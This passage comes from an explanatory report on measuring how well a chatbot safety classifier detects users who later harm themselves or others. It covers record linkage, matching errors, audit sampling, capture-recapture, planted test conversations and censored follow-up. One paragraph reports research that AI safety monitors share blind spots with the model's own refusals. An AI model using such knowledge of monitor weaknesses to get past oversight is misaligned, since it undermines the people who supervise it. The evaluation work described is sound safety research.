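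| News reports | Public details of an event, sometimes including chatbot use | Mass killings, very young victims and stories about AI |
| Lawsuits | Long extracts from chats, with dates | Deaths after troubling conversations, where relatives found the chats and could sue |
| Government data requests | That an agency was investigating an account's user | Crimes in which the police already knew about the account |

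A death register is the best source for suicides, but it can't be used to identify killers, because a murder victim's death certificate doesn't include the killer's name. Court records can be used to identify killers who survive. In 73 of the 173 attacks in the U.S. Secret Service study, the attacker died by suicide or was killed by police or bystanders. An evaluator who searched only for convictions would miss these attacks, about four in ten of the total. The same search would miss the Tumbler Ridge attack, because the attacker killed herself.

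A company could learn a lot about its classifier's precision from police feedback. It could ask what officers found after each referral, such as a weapon, a victim who had already received threats, or someone who was only writing a novel. But officers who find nothing may have little reason to reply, and police feedback doesn't cover people the company never reported.

Lawsuits can produce more of the conversation than any other source. OpenAI (2026) describes its process for lawyers who want user data in civil cases. But the families who sue aren't a random sample of bereaved families. A man who asked a chatbot only for recipes before killing himself probably won't appear in a lawsuit against the company, even though a calculation of sensitivity should include him.

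Government requests for user data can connect a person under investigation with an account, which backward linkage requires. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports that the company received 620 requests for non-content data, such as names, email addresses and payment details, in the first half of 2026. It also received 146 requests for content, such as the text of chats, and 28 emergency requests, in which an agency seeks data to prevent a death or serious injury.

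Government requests for OpenAI user data are growing quickly. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for the second half of 2024 lists 57 non-content requests, 13 content requests and one emergency request. The report for the second half of 2025 lists 224, 75 and 10. Content requests therefore rose nearly sixfold in a year. The increase isn't evidence that users have become more violent, because more people may be using ChatGPT, or more detectives may have thought of asking for chats.

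The totals don't include the suspected offence or how the case ended, so an outsider can't tell a murder inquiry from a fraud inquiry. A smaller company may also receive too few requests to evaluate anything. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* for the second half of 2025 lists two content requests, 20 non-content requests and no emergency requests.

A company could learn more from the individual requests. For each one about violence, staff could check whether the classifier had flagged the account before the alleged offence, then ask the police how the case ended. Requests that followed the company's own referral would make the classifier look more sensitive than it is, so staff should exclude them. Even then, requests would over-represent cases where the police knew about the account, perhaps from a seized phone. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires a request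 to contain enough information to identify the account unambiguously. Agencies outside the United States may also have to go through an international treaty procedure, which could discourage requests about less serious crimes.

### Deciding whether two records belong to the same person

An evaluator with a list of accounts and a list of events has to decide which records refer to the same person. Exact matching accepts a pair only if the chosen details are identical. It makes few false matches when those details are distinctive, but it misses pairs whose details differ even slightly. *Probabilistic record linkage* (Sayers, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which the same four people appear in two files. Matching on first and last name finds only one of them, because of differences such as "Steele" and "Steel".

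Probabilistic matching treats each detail as a piece of evidence. The standard method, which Fellegi and Sunter set out in 1969, uses the same kind of likelihood ratio that measures the strength of a flag. For each detail, m is the probability that it agrees when two records belong to the same person, and u is the probability that it agrees when they belong to different people. Typing errors and house moves reduce m, while coincidences raise u. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to record-linkage software, explains how to combine them:

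match weight = log₂(prior odds) + the sum of log₂(m ÷ u) over the details that agree

When a detail disagrees, its term is log₂((1 − m) ÷ (1 − u)), which is normally negative. Each additional point of weight doubles the odds that the records belong to the same person.

Suppose the evaluator compares the 100,800 flagged accounts with a register of 50,000 suicides, and expects about 500 of the flagged users to be in it. There are about five billion possible pairs, so the prior odds that a random pair matches are about 1 to 10 million, which is a weight of −23.3. One account belongs to Owen Halvorsen of Dayton, Ohio, born on 14 March 1998. The register contains an Owen Halvorsen with the same birth date and town. The values for birth dates in this table come from Splink's guide, and the others are invented:

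| Detail | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full name | 0.90 | 0.00005 | +14.1 | −3.3 |
| Birth date | 0.98 | 0.0001 | +13.3 | −5.6 |
| Town | 0.70 | 0.01 | +6.1 | −1.7 |

If the name, birth date and town all agree, the total weight is about 10. The odds are then about 1,200 to 1, so the probability that both records belong to the same man is 99.9 percent. If the register listed him in Cleveland instead, the total would be 2.4 and the probability 84 percent. If the company had never asked for his birth date, agreement on name and town alone would give a total of −3 and a probability of 11 percent.

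A match on a common name is weaker evidence than a match on a rare one, so the evaluator should use a higher u for John Smith than for Owen Halvorsen. Adding the weights also assumes that the details agree or disagree independently of one another. This isn't quite true if, for example, most of the country's Halvorsens live near Dayton, but Sayers and colleagues report that the weights are thought to be fairly accurate anyway. Evaluators set two thresholds for the total weight. They accept pairs above the higher one, reject pairs below the lower one, and have a person check those in between.

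The m values for chatbot accounts could be much lower than these. *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors* reports that postcodes agreed in only 68 percent of true matches even in hospital records, where patients have good reason to give the right address. Someone who types a birth date to get past an age check may have no good reason to enter the real one.

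### What matching errors do to precision

When the outcome is death, a match to a death record is the evidence that the person died. Doidge and Harron (2019) explain in *Reflections on modern methods* that missing a true match therefore makes a dead user look alive, while a false match makes a living user look dead. In an evaluation of flags, missed matches make correct flags count as false alarms, and false matches make false alarms count as correct flags.

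Moore, Amin and colleagues (2014), in *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies*, measured both errors on Australian prisoners whose fate was already known. Of 311 who had died in prison, linkage to the national death index found 275. Of 7,558 who were still alive, it matched 23 to somebody's death. The linkage thus had a sensitivity of 88.4 percent and a specificity of 99.7 percent, which is very good. The number of events that such a linkage finds is:

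events found = (sensitivity × true events) + (1 − specificity) × people without the event

If the linkage of the 100,800 flagged accounts were equally accurate, it would find 707 of the 800 true events and add about 300 false ones. The apparent precision would be 1.0 percent, compared with a true precision of 0.8 percent. The two figures are close only because the missed events partly offset the false ones.

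Missed and false matches don't cancel out when the outcome is rarer. Suppose the evaluator counts only attacks on other people, and 40 of the flagged users commit one. With the same error rates, linkage finds 35 of them and wrongly adds about 302 people, so nine in ten of the supposed attackers attacked nobody. Apparent precision is 0.33 percent, more than eight times the true figure of 0.04 percent.

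Moore and colleagues rearranged the formula to recover the true number:

true events = (events found − people × (1 − specificity)) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For 338 events found, the formula gives the correct answer of about 40 attacks. But if the evaluator assumed a specificity of 99.8 percent, it would give about 154, and at 99.6 percent it would give a negative number. An evaluator therefore can't use the error rates from a study of prisoners. The false-match rate also depends on the size of the register, since a small one has fewer wrong people to match with.

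Moore and colleagues conclude that, for rare events, avoiding false matches matters much more than finding every true one. They recommend repeating the analysis with exact matches only. If the classifier's precision then falls sharply, many of the events that only looser matching found were probably false matches, though exact matching will also have missed some true ones.

Missed matches do more damage when they affect some people more than others. *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* reports that systematic reviews have found that linkage often misses vulnerable and hard-to-reach people. *(Almost) all of entity resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2022) describes a Georgia law that required voter registrations to match other official records exactly. A misspelt name could put a registration on hold, and one researcher showed that the law could mainly affect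 non-white voters. If an evaluation matched flags to later records in the same way, a group whose names officials often misspell would seem to have more false alarms than it did.

Matching errors can also depend on the outcome. In simulations of hospital infections, *Evaluating bias due to data linkage error in electronic healthcare records* found that estimated infection rates were most biased when matching errors were associated with infection. Someone planning a murder has more reason than most users to sign up under a false name. If attackers hide their identities more often than other people do, linkage will more often miss the people the classifier was right to flag.

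### Second accounts and deleted chats

OpenAI tries to detect banned users who open new accounts, but it discovered the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account only after her name became public, according to O'Leary. Her name let OpenAI work backwards from the attacker to her two accounts, which until then could have belonged to different people as far as the company knew.

A missed match can make one person look like two, an error Doidge and Harron call splitting. They call the opposite error, in which a false match combines two people, merging. Splitting is likely to be especially common among flagged users, because a ban gives them a reason to open another account. If the first account was flagged, the second was not, and the person later did harm, counting by account gives one correct flag and one missed case, while counting by person gives only one correct flag. Merging can happen when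 a family shares an account, and a teenager's messages of despair may then be attributed to the parent who pays for it.

By the time an event is discovered, the chats may have been deleted. Users made 751,976 deletion requests to OpenAI in 2024, and the company completed 739,248 of them at least in part, according to OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026). Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI might not keep records unless an agency asks it to. After a valid request, OpenAI's American company keeps the data for 90 days, and an agency can extend that by another 90. These requests can't help with an attack that nobody has yet connected to an account.

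For most measurements, including sensitivity and precision, a record of the score, its date, the classifier version and whether it raised a flag would be enough, without the chats themselves. Keeping even that record after a user has asked for deletion may be unlawful in some places, and the company would need legal advice before promising to delete everything. If it does delete the scores, it should count how many were lost, because someone about to commit a crime may be unusually keen to erase their chat history.

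### Linking without revealing who was flagged

Sending a death registry the names of 100,800 flagged people would reveal that a company considered each of them dangerous, though nearly all of them are harmless. The registry's reply would tell the company which of its users have died, which it has no need to know. Privacy law may forbid either disclosure, and registries have their own rules about who may search their records.

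A trusted third party can reduce the problem by matching the records without seeing the scores or causes of death. The company gives each account a random number and sends the third party the numbers, names, birth dates and towns. The registry does the same with its records. The third party finds the matches and passes only the pairs of numbers to a separate analyst, who combines the scores with the causes of death without seeing any names and publishes the totals. If the company also includes the random group from the case-cohort study, being on its list doesn't reveal that a person was flagged.

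The company and the registry can also scramble the names with a shared secret key, so that the third party compares codes instead of names. Simple scrambling has the same weakness as exact matching, because "Steele" and "Steel" produce different codes. *De-identified Bayesian personal identity matching for privacy-preserving record linkage despite errors* presents a method designed to handle such mistakes. Encryption can't supply a birth date that the company never collected or correct a false name.

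Researchers could also recruit people who have survived a suicide attempt, ask them when it happened, and have them download and share their old chats. OpenAI received more than 1.6 million data access requests in 2024, so many users already know how to get their data. The researchers could run the classifier on chats from the weeks before each attempt and from earlier weeks in the same person's history, without having to guess whose account it was. This would provide dated attempts, which the study of teenagers' phone keyboards lacked.

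A study of chats volunteered by people who survived a suicide attempt would still need people who had never attempted suicide, because comparing good and bad weeks in survivors' lives can't show how often the classifier flags everyone else. It would also leave out everyone who died, and probably many who were too ashamed or unwell to take part. This method would work much better for suicide than for murder, since few people who have tried to kill someone will volunteer their chats.

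## How can one find out what the classifier missed?

Reviewers at a chatbot company normally read what the classifier flags and little else. If they judge 300 flagged accounts to be serious, those are the only serious accounts the company knows about. The classifier's sensitivity then appears to be 100 percent, but only because nobody has looked for the serious accounts it missed.

Working backwards from attackers to their accounts reveals a few of the cases the classifier missed, but only where the attack became known and someone could find the account. To learn about the rest, the company has to examine accounts that the classifier classified as harmless.

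### Reading some of the unflagged accounts

Doctors have the same problem with screening tests. They usually recommend a biopsy only for men with a high result on the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, so they seldom find out which men with a low result have the disease. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, use the PSA test to illustrate verification bias, the error that arises when the test result influences who gets checked.

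A company can estimate what the classifier missed by having people review an audit sample, which is a random sample of accounts that includes unflagged ones. Suppose a service has 10,000 accounts and the classifier flags 1,000. Reviewers read all 1,000 and judge 300 to be serious. They also read a random 900 of the 9,000 unflagged accounts and judge nine to be serious.

Counting only the accounts that somebody read, the classifier caught 300 of 309, a sensitivity of 97 percent. But the reviewers read every flagged account and only one in ten of the others, so each of the nine stands for ten. The classifier therefore missed about 90 serious accounts, and its sensitivity is 300 ÷ 390, or 77 percent. Begg and Greenes published this correction in 1983. When reviewers have read all the flagged accounts, it is:

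sensitivity = serious flagged ÷ (serious flagged + serious in sample × unflagged accounts ÷ accounts sampled)

The same weighting raises specificity from 56 to 93 percent, because the accounts nobody read were mostly harmless. Precision stays at 30 percent. As Alonzo explains, precision is unbiased when the flag alone determines who gets checked, because it is calculated only among flagged people.

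The correction assumes that only the flag affects whether someone reads an account, according to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*. If the 900 came from users whose relatives had complained to the company, nine serious accounts among them wouldn't imply 90 among all 9,000. The company should choose the 900 with a random number generator.

Even a properly chosen sample gives a rough answer when it contains few missed cases. Finding nine missed accounts in a sample of 900 is compatible with about 41 to 170 in total, so the sensitivity could plausibly lie between 64 and 88 percent. Cronin and Vickers give an example with 500 patients in which the correction lowers sensitivity from 91 to 57 percent, based on five cancers among 40 patients with normal scans. With two cancers it would be 77 percent, and with one it would be 87 percent. They also describe a study of a cervical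 cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100 percent because it had found no missed cases. A single missed case would have reduced the figure to 70 percent.

Reviewers' mistakes also affect the sensitivity estimate. If they wrongly judged one in 200 harmless accounts to be serious, four or five of the nine would be errors and the true sensitivity would be about 87 percent. Having two more people read those nine accounts would take very little time. All of these figures are also based on reviewers' verdicts, which are only a proxy for what the users later do.

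### Why the same sample finds no attacks

The audit sample works in this example because reviewers consider 1 percent of the unflagged accounts serious. Real attacks and suicides are far rarer. On the invented service with 100 million accounts, the classifier misses 200 future cases, or about two per million unflagged accounts. If the company follows 10,000 unflagged accounts for a year, the sample has a 98 percent chance of containing none of them.

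Finding no missed cases in a sample doesn't mean the classifier missed none. According to the rule of three, if a sample of n accounts contains no cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ n. At that rate, a sample of n accounts would contain no cases about 5 percent of the time. For a sample of 10,000 accounts, the upper limit is 0.03 percent, or about 30,000 missed cases among 100 million accounts. Since the classifier caught 800 cases, its sensitivity could be anywhere from about 3 to 100 percent.

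To bring the limit down to 200 missed cases, the company would have to follow 1.5 million unflagged accounts and find no cases among them. Finding none would be unlikely, because a sample of that size contains three cases on average. The company would also need a year of linked records for each account.

Researchers who test language models for rare failures have run into the same limit. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 2,000 responses per model typically contain no failures. A count of zero doesn't establish the failure rate, so the researchers can't tell whether further training lowered it.

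### Sampling more heavily at high scores

A company can get more from the same number of readings by choosing more of the accounts that scored just below the threshold. In the example with 10,000 accounts, the reviewers might divide their 900 readings like this:

| Unflagged accounts | Number | Read | Judged serious | Each stands for | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 1,000 | 500 | 35 | 2 | 70 |
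| The rest | 8,000 | 400 | 1 | 20 | 20 |

The estimate is still 90, but it is now based on 36 missed cases instead of nine. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, falls from about 28 accounts to 21. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the single case in the bottom row. If the reviewers had found two cases there, the estimate would be 110.

Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, uses this idea every day to measure how often people see content that breaks its rules (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). An item's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its number of views multiplied by its risk score, with a small constant that gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance. A language model labels the sample, and the system divides each item's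 contribution to the estimate by its chance of selection. These samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone.

The risk scores affect only which items get selected, so bad scores make the estimate less precise without biasing it. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues made the scores much worse at separating violations from ordinary content. The average estimate stayed within 0.3 percent of the true value, but the confidence interval grew 63 percent wider. Relying too heavily on the scores can also reduce precision. When the researchers raised the score to the fourth power, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few low-scoring items then carried very large weights.

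False positives among the labels are a greater danger, because they can outnumber the real violations when those are rare. Pinterest therefore sends a random subset of each sample to human reviewers. When an estimate jumps, experts check the items that contributed most to it before the company treats the jump as real.

Pinterest's method for measuring how common violations are can also estimate a classifier's sensitivity. In *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), researchers tested this on a classifier that looks for paragraphs about wages. They sorted the text into ten groups and drew 60 examples from each. Over 1,000 repetitions, this method and ordinary random sampling both gave an average sensitivity of about 0.95, but the spread of the estimates was 0.014 with the ten groups and 0.034 with random sampling.

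Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combined the two approaches to estimate a classifier's overall error rate. They sorted cases into groups, then favoured the riskier cases within each group. For a program that misread 1 percent of handwritten digits, 100 labels chosen this way gave an estimate with about one-ninth the mean squared error of one from 100 random labels. On a breast cancer dataset, sampling by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores predicted the errors poorly. Adding the groups corrected this. On two other datasets, sampling by score alone did better than the combination.

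These methods save effort only if the missed cases tend to score fairly high. On the invented service, the loose threshold would catch 150 of the 200 missed cases by flagging another 1.9 million accounts. A sample of 190,000 from that band would contain about 15 missed cases, whereas an equally large sample of all unflagged accounts would probably contain none. The other 50 cases are scattered among 98 million low-scoring accounts. They may include the man who asks only when a building closes, whom any sample small enough to review would almost certainly miss.

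### An audit of real conversations

Stamatis and colleagues carried out one of the few published audits of what a safety classifier missed in live use. They randomly sampled 20,000 conversations with the mental-health chatbot Ash, half from September 2025 and half from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

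Psychologists confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 80 conversations that the language model flagged but the app's safety classifier did not. The classifier shows a banner with crisis resources, but the chatbot can also offer them in its reply, and it had done so in 77 of the 80. The other three conversations were about self-injury. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of the session.

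This procedure can't find a conversation that both the classifier and the language model missed, so the researchers added two checks. In the first, they looked at 318 conversations from September that the language model had flagged in only one or two of its four readings, and found none in which a user at risk had received no crisis resources. By the rule of three, the rate of such failures in this group could still be as high as 0.94 percent.

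In the second check, clinicians did a blind reading of 600 random conversations and found six that contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The language model had flagged all six, but with so few cases, the 95 percent interval for its sensitivity runs from 54 to 100 percent. The chatbot had provided crisis resources in all six. With no failures in 600 conversations, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.5 percent, so the full set of 20,000 could contain up to about 100 failures, while the researchers found three.

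The 600 conversations also give a rough estimate of the share of relevant conversations that the safety classifier caught. Six of the 600 were relevant, which implies about 200 among the 20,000. The classifier missed at least 80, so it caught at most 120, or 60 percent. But six in 600 is compatible with a true rate of relevant conversations anywhere between 0.4 and 2.2 percent. At the higher rate, the classifier could have caught as many as 81 percent, and at the lower rate almost none.

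Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that their random sample could easily miss a rare but serious kind of failure. People who agree to share their chats may also differ from those who don't.

### Comparing two detectors

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and later making a second catch. If a quarter of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. The method is called capture-recapture, and it can estimate how many cases two detectors both missed:

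total cases = (cases found by A × cases found by B) ÷ cases found by both

Suppose the classifier finds 300 serious accounts and a second detector, such as a system for reports from worried relatives, finds 130. If 100 accounts appear on both lists, the estimated total is 300 × 130 ÷ 100, or 390. Together the detectors found 330, so they missed about 60. The classifier's estimated sensitivity is 77 percent, because it caught 100 of the 130 accounts that the second detector found.

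The calculation assumes that a case found by one detector is no more likely than any other case to be found by the second. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) warns that this assumption is often doubtful and that the estimate is biased when it is false. It is probably false for threats. Suppose there are 600 serious accounts, half with explicit threats and half with quiet ones. The classifier catches 270 explicit cases and 30 quiet ones, and the second detector catches 120 explicit cases and 10 quiet ones. If they overlap only by chance within each group, about 109 accounts appear on both lists. The formula then gives a total of 358 serious accounts and a sensitivity of 84 percent for the classifier, when its true sensitivity is 50 percent.

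There is evidence that AI detectors share blind spots in this way. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested monitors that look for harmful requests, with each threshold set to flag 1 percent of ordinary prompts. In one comparison, all five monitors caught a larger share of the requests that the chatbot had refused than of those it had answered. For one monitor the difference was only 10 percent, but another caught refused requests about three times as often. A company that used the chatbot's refusals as its second detector would therefore tend to overestimate its classifier's sensitivity. Using two language models trained on similar text as the detectors could cause the same problem.

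One solution is to use a random sample as the second detector. Random selection doesn't favour cases that are easy for the classifier to catch, so the two detectors are independent by design. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) calls such a sample an "anchor stream". *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) lists the conditions it must meet, including that almost everyone selected takes part and that the test makes no errors, though the requirement of an error-free test can be relaxed. For a chatbot company, this sample would be the audit sample again, and it contains too few attacks for the same reason.

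An evaluator could also apply capture-recapture to the attackers, by comparing those named in news reports with those whose accounts the police asked about. But the person behind a notorious attack is more likely to appear in both sources, which would make the estimated total too low.

### Learning from the cases already known

A company may know of some users who went on to harm someone. Its other users are a mixture of harmless people and undiscovered cases. Positive-unlabelled learning tries to estimate how many undiscovered cases there are. A program learns what distinguishes the known cases, then estimates what share of the other users resemble them closely enough to be cases too.

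Estimates of how many cases were missed depend heavily on how the known cases were identified. Kumar, Viszolay and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans’ Electronic Health Records*, studied 1.3 million American veterans, of whom 1.85 percent had a diagnosis code for self-harm. Assuming that these coded patients were a random sample of all the veterans who had ever harmed themselves, they estimated that 1.65 percent of the uncoded veterans had also done so. They thought this assumption unrealistic, because doctors may record some kinds of self-harm more reliably than others. When they divided the coded patients into 14 groups and estimated each group's uncoded cases separately, the estimate was 8.77 percent, more than five times as high.

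To check both figures, four reviewers searched the clinical notes of 97 veterans with no diagnosis code for self-harm, chosen to cover nearly the full range of predicted probabilities. They found self-harm in 39, fewer than the program had predicted. Adjusting the probabilities to match brought the estimate down to 6.18 percent, with an interval from 4.1 to 8.7 percent. By that estimate, diagnosis codes captured only about 23 percent of the veterans whose records mentioned self-harm.

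The reviewers missed cases too. In 11 of the 39 records, at least one of the four overlooked the evidence, even though they had search tools and spent between 25 minutes and two hours on each chart. A reviewer who reads 60 flagged conversations a day has about eight minutes for each and will probably miss more.

A chatbot company might have only 20 known attackers to learn from, whereas Kumar and colleagues had 24,625 known cases. The program would look for more people like those 20, so it would still count an attacker who wrote to the chatbot in a completely different way as harmless.

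### Planting test cases

The company can also write conversations that should be flagged and insert them into live traffic, so it isn't limited to the few real cases. If the classifier flags 270 of 300 planted conversations, its sensitivity to them is 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 86 to 93 percent. If the reviewers don't know which conversations are planted, the exercise also tests whether they notice threats during routine work. Someone has to keep track of the planted conversations so that nobody reports one to the police.

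But the 90 percent applies to real users only if the planted conversations resemble theirs, and writing realistic ones is hard. Stamatis and colleagues point to research in which simulated users, even those played by the best language models, were too agreeable. Real users can also write things that a test writer wouldn't think of. One Ash user invented a code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours showed how close the user was to acting. Black meant "intensely thinking of it" and red meant "about to do it". When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier didn't flag it, although the chatbot interpreted it correctly and offered crisis resources.

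Whoever writes the test cases may also share the classifier's assumptions. Engineers who think of threats as explicit statements will plant explicit statements, which the classifier finds easily. Planted cases are therefore better at revealing failures than at measuring sensitivity. If the classifier misses a plain threat in Portuguese, the company has found a definite weakness. Even if it catches all 300 planted threats, the company learns much less about how well it detects dangerous people who never make a threat.

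### How many events are enough?

Suppose an evaluator links 20 attackers to their accounts and finds that the classifier flagged 14 of them before they attacked. The estimated sensitivity is 70 percent, but the exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 88 percent. If the true sensitivity were 46 percent, the classifier would catch 14 or more of 20 attackers about one time in 40, and if it were 88 percent, it would catch 14 or fewer about as rarely.

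A rival classifier that caught 17 of the 20 would have an interval from 62 to 97 percent, which overlaps heavily with the first. To narrow the interval to about five percentage points either side of 70 percent, the evaluator would need around 320 attackers. If 50 users of the invented service attack someone each year, collecting that many cases would take more than six years, even if the evaluator could link every attacker to an account, and the company would surely have replaced the classifier by then.

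In *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, Fanshawe and Fazel argue that rarity can have "a prohibitive impact on sample size requirements", because researchers need to observe enough events to develop a model. They write mainly about suicide, where the risk in most populations is below 1 percent. The risk on the invented service is 1,000 times lower than that.

Research on suicide attempts suggests that a small number of events, rather than a low rate, makes classifiers hard to evaluate. For *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events*, Minus, Coley and colleagues (2025) ran simulations based on the records of 3 million American mental health patients, 0.92 percent of whom had attempted suicide within 90 days of a visit. They varied the rate and the sample size separately. The reliability of estimated sensitivity depended on the number of events,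 and that of specificity on the number of people without the event. With about 1,000 events, estimates of the area under the ROC curve had almost no bias at any of the three rates tested. But precision depended on the rate even in very large samples.

This is more consistent with Fanshawe and Fazel than it seems. At a rate of 0.92 percent, 1,000 events require about 109,000 patients, which a large health system can manage. At one in 100,000, they require 100 million people, so an evaluation would have to follow everyone on the invented service for a year and learn every outcome. A very large chatbot company might gather enough cases of suicide if it could link its accounts to death records, but no company could gather enough cases of mass shootings.

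An evaluator with only 20 linked attackers should still publish the result, with its interval. Catching 14 of 20 is good evidence against a claim that the classifier catches 95 percent of attackers, because at that sensitivity it would miss six or more of 20 only about once in 3,000 times. But the interval accounts only for chance in which attackers entered the sample, not for bias in how they became known. If there is such a bias, the true sensitivity could be well below the interval's lower end of 46 percent, and adding more attackers found in the same way would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

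## What can be concluded from flags that have not yet been followed by an event?

The fact that a flagged person has hurt nobody since the flag is very weak evidence of a false alarm if the company flagged them last Tuesday, and much stronger evidence if it flagged them three years ago. An evaluation that counts both flags as false alarms will make almost any classifier look worse than it is.

Statisticians call this problem right-censoring. Observation stops before either the event happens or the horizon ends, so the missing part of the record is at the right-hand end of the timeline.

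### A thousand flags in a year

Suppose a company flags 1,000 accounts, each belonging to a different person, at an even pace from 1 January to 31 December. Each person has a 4 percent chance of the outcome within 12 months of being flagged, so 40 people will eventually have it within that time. The hazard is constant, meaning that anyone who has not yet had the outcome is equally likely to have it on any given day.

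On 31 December, an evaluator counts the events so far. The people flagged in early January have been followed for nearly a year, but those flagged at Christmas have been followed for only a week. The average follow-up is six months, so only about 20 events have happened. The raw precision is 2 percent, half the true figure. The error would be larger on a fast-growing service, because more of the flags would be recent.

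The count of 20 events can only rise, so if the matches are correct, the precision for these 1,000 flags is at least 2 percent. If there had been no events, the evaluator could use the rule of three to get an upper limit on the yearly risk, but would have to divide 3 by the total observation time rather than by the number of accounts. A thousand accounts observed for an average of six months make 500 account-years, so the yearly risk could plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ 500, or 0.6 percent.

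### Estimating the risk over the full 12 months

The simplest remedy is to wait another year, until every account has had its 12 months. Suicide researchers often do something similar. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* looked for outcomes up to 90 days after a visit, and its records ended on 31 December 2021, so it had to stop including visits in early October. The delay is minor when the follow-up period is 90 days, but when it is a year, the oldest flags are two years old before the result is ready.

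Dropping the accounts whose outcome is still unknown can inflate the measured precision. On 31 December, that leaves only the two or three accounts flagged on 1 January and the 20 that have already had the outcome. About 20 of 23 flags then appear correct, a precision of almost 90 percent.

In *An empirical analysis of dealing with patients who are lost to follow-up*, Reps, Rijnbeek and colleagues (2021) tested this rule on models that predicted nausea in people treated for depression. They filled in missing outcomes so that all 86,360 patients had a known result after three years, then cut short the records of the sickest patients in the training data. When 90 percent of those records were cut short, a model trained under the rule had an area under the ROC curve of 0.92 on its training data but only 0.59 on complete data. A model trained on everyone, with unknown outcomes counted as no event,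 scored 0.68 on the complete data, although such models tended to underestimate the risk.

The Kaplan-Meier method uses data from each account for as long as someone was observing it. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) explains the method with 100 cancer patients, of whom five die at the end of the first year and ten more at the end of the second. The chance of surviving the first year is 95 percent, and the chance of surviving the second, for those who reach it, is 85 ÷ 95, or 89.5 percent. Multiplying the two gives an 85 percent chance of surviving both years. A patient who joined the study a year ago can count towards the first year's figure but not the second's.

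For the 1,000 flags, the calculation on 31 December looks roughly like this:

| Months since the flag | Average number under observation | Events | Risk in the period | Still without an event at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 871 | 9 | 1.03% | 99.0% |
| 3–6 | 616 | 6 | 0.97% | 98.0% |
| 6–9 | 366 | 4 | 1.09% | 96.9% |
| 9–12 | 121 | 1 | 0.83% | 96.1% |

Each figure in the last column is the one above it multiplied by the share of people who had no event during the period. The estimated 12-month risk is 100 − 96.1, or 3.9 percent, which is close to the true 4 percent. The full method recalculates at every event instead of every three months, but here that makes hardly any difference.

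The estimate is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of about 2 to 7 percent. It also depends on the single event in the last row. Without that event the estimate would be 3.1 percent, and with a second it would be 4.7 percent. Waiting for all 40 events would narrow the interval to about 3 to 5.4 percent.

Another method gives each observed event a weight, to stand for similar events that the evaluator hasn't had time to see. An event nine months after a flag could have appeared by 31 December only if the company raised the flag before the end of March. That is true of a quarter of the accounts, so the event counts as four. The general rule is:

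weight = 1 ÷ probability of still being under observation when the event happened

If we use the middle of each period in the table, the 20 events become weighted counts of 10.3, 9.6, 10.7 and 8, or about 39 in total. Dividing by 1,000 again gives 3.9 percent. Statisticians call the weights inverse-probability-of-censoring weights. *Reduction techniques for survival analysis* describes how to train a classifier with them. Each person with a known outcome is weighted by the inverse of their estimated chance of remaining under observation, and anyone whose observation ended too early gets a weight of zero.

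The weights are more flexible than the basic Kaplan-Meier method because they can allow the chance of remaining under observation to differ between groups, such as teenagers and adults. But one event in the last period counts as eight, so a single mistaken match there would add 0.8 percentage points to the estimate. *Methodologies for the Emulation of Biomarker-Guided Trials Using Observational Data* warns that extreme weights can bias results.

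### Sensitivity depends on the date too

A flag that counts as a false positive at 90 days can become a true positive by the end of a year. *Time-Dependent ROC Curves for Censored Survival Data and a Diagnostic Marker* (Heagerty, Lumley and Pepe, 2000) therefore proposes a separate ROC curve for each length of follow-up. Sensitivity at time t is the share of people who have had the outcome by then who were flagged. Specificity at time t is the share of people who have not had the outcome by then who were not flagged.

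Suppose a company scores everyone on 1 January, and 100 of them attack someone during the year. The classifier flagged 16 of the 20 who attack in January and 24 of the 80 who attack later, so its sensitivity is 80 percent at one month but 40 percent at a year. *Survival model predictive accuracy and ROC curves* (Heagerty and Zheng, 2005) also considers accuracy at a particular time after the score. Measured that way, sensitivity after January is only 30 percent, which the yearly figure partly obscures because it includes the January attacks.

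When follow-up is incomplete, an evaluator can estimate the risk separately for flagged people and for everyone, then combine the two:

sensitivity at t = share of people flagged × risk among the flagged by t ÷ risk among everyone by t

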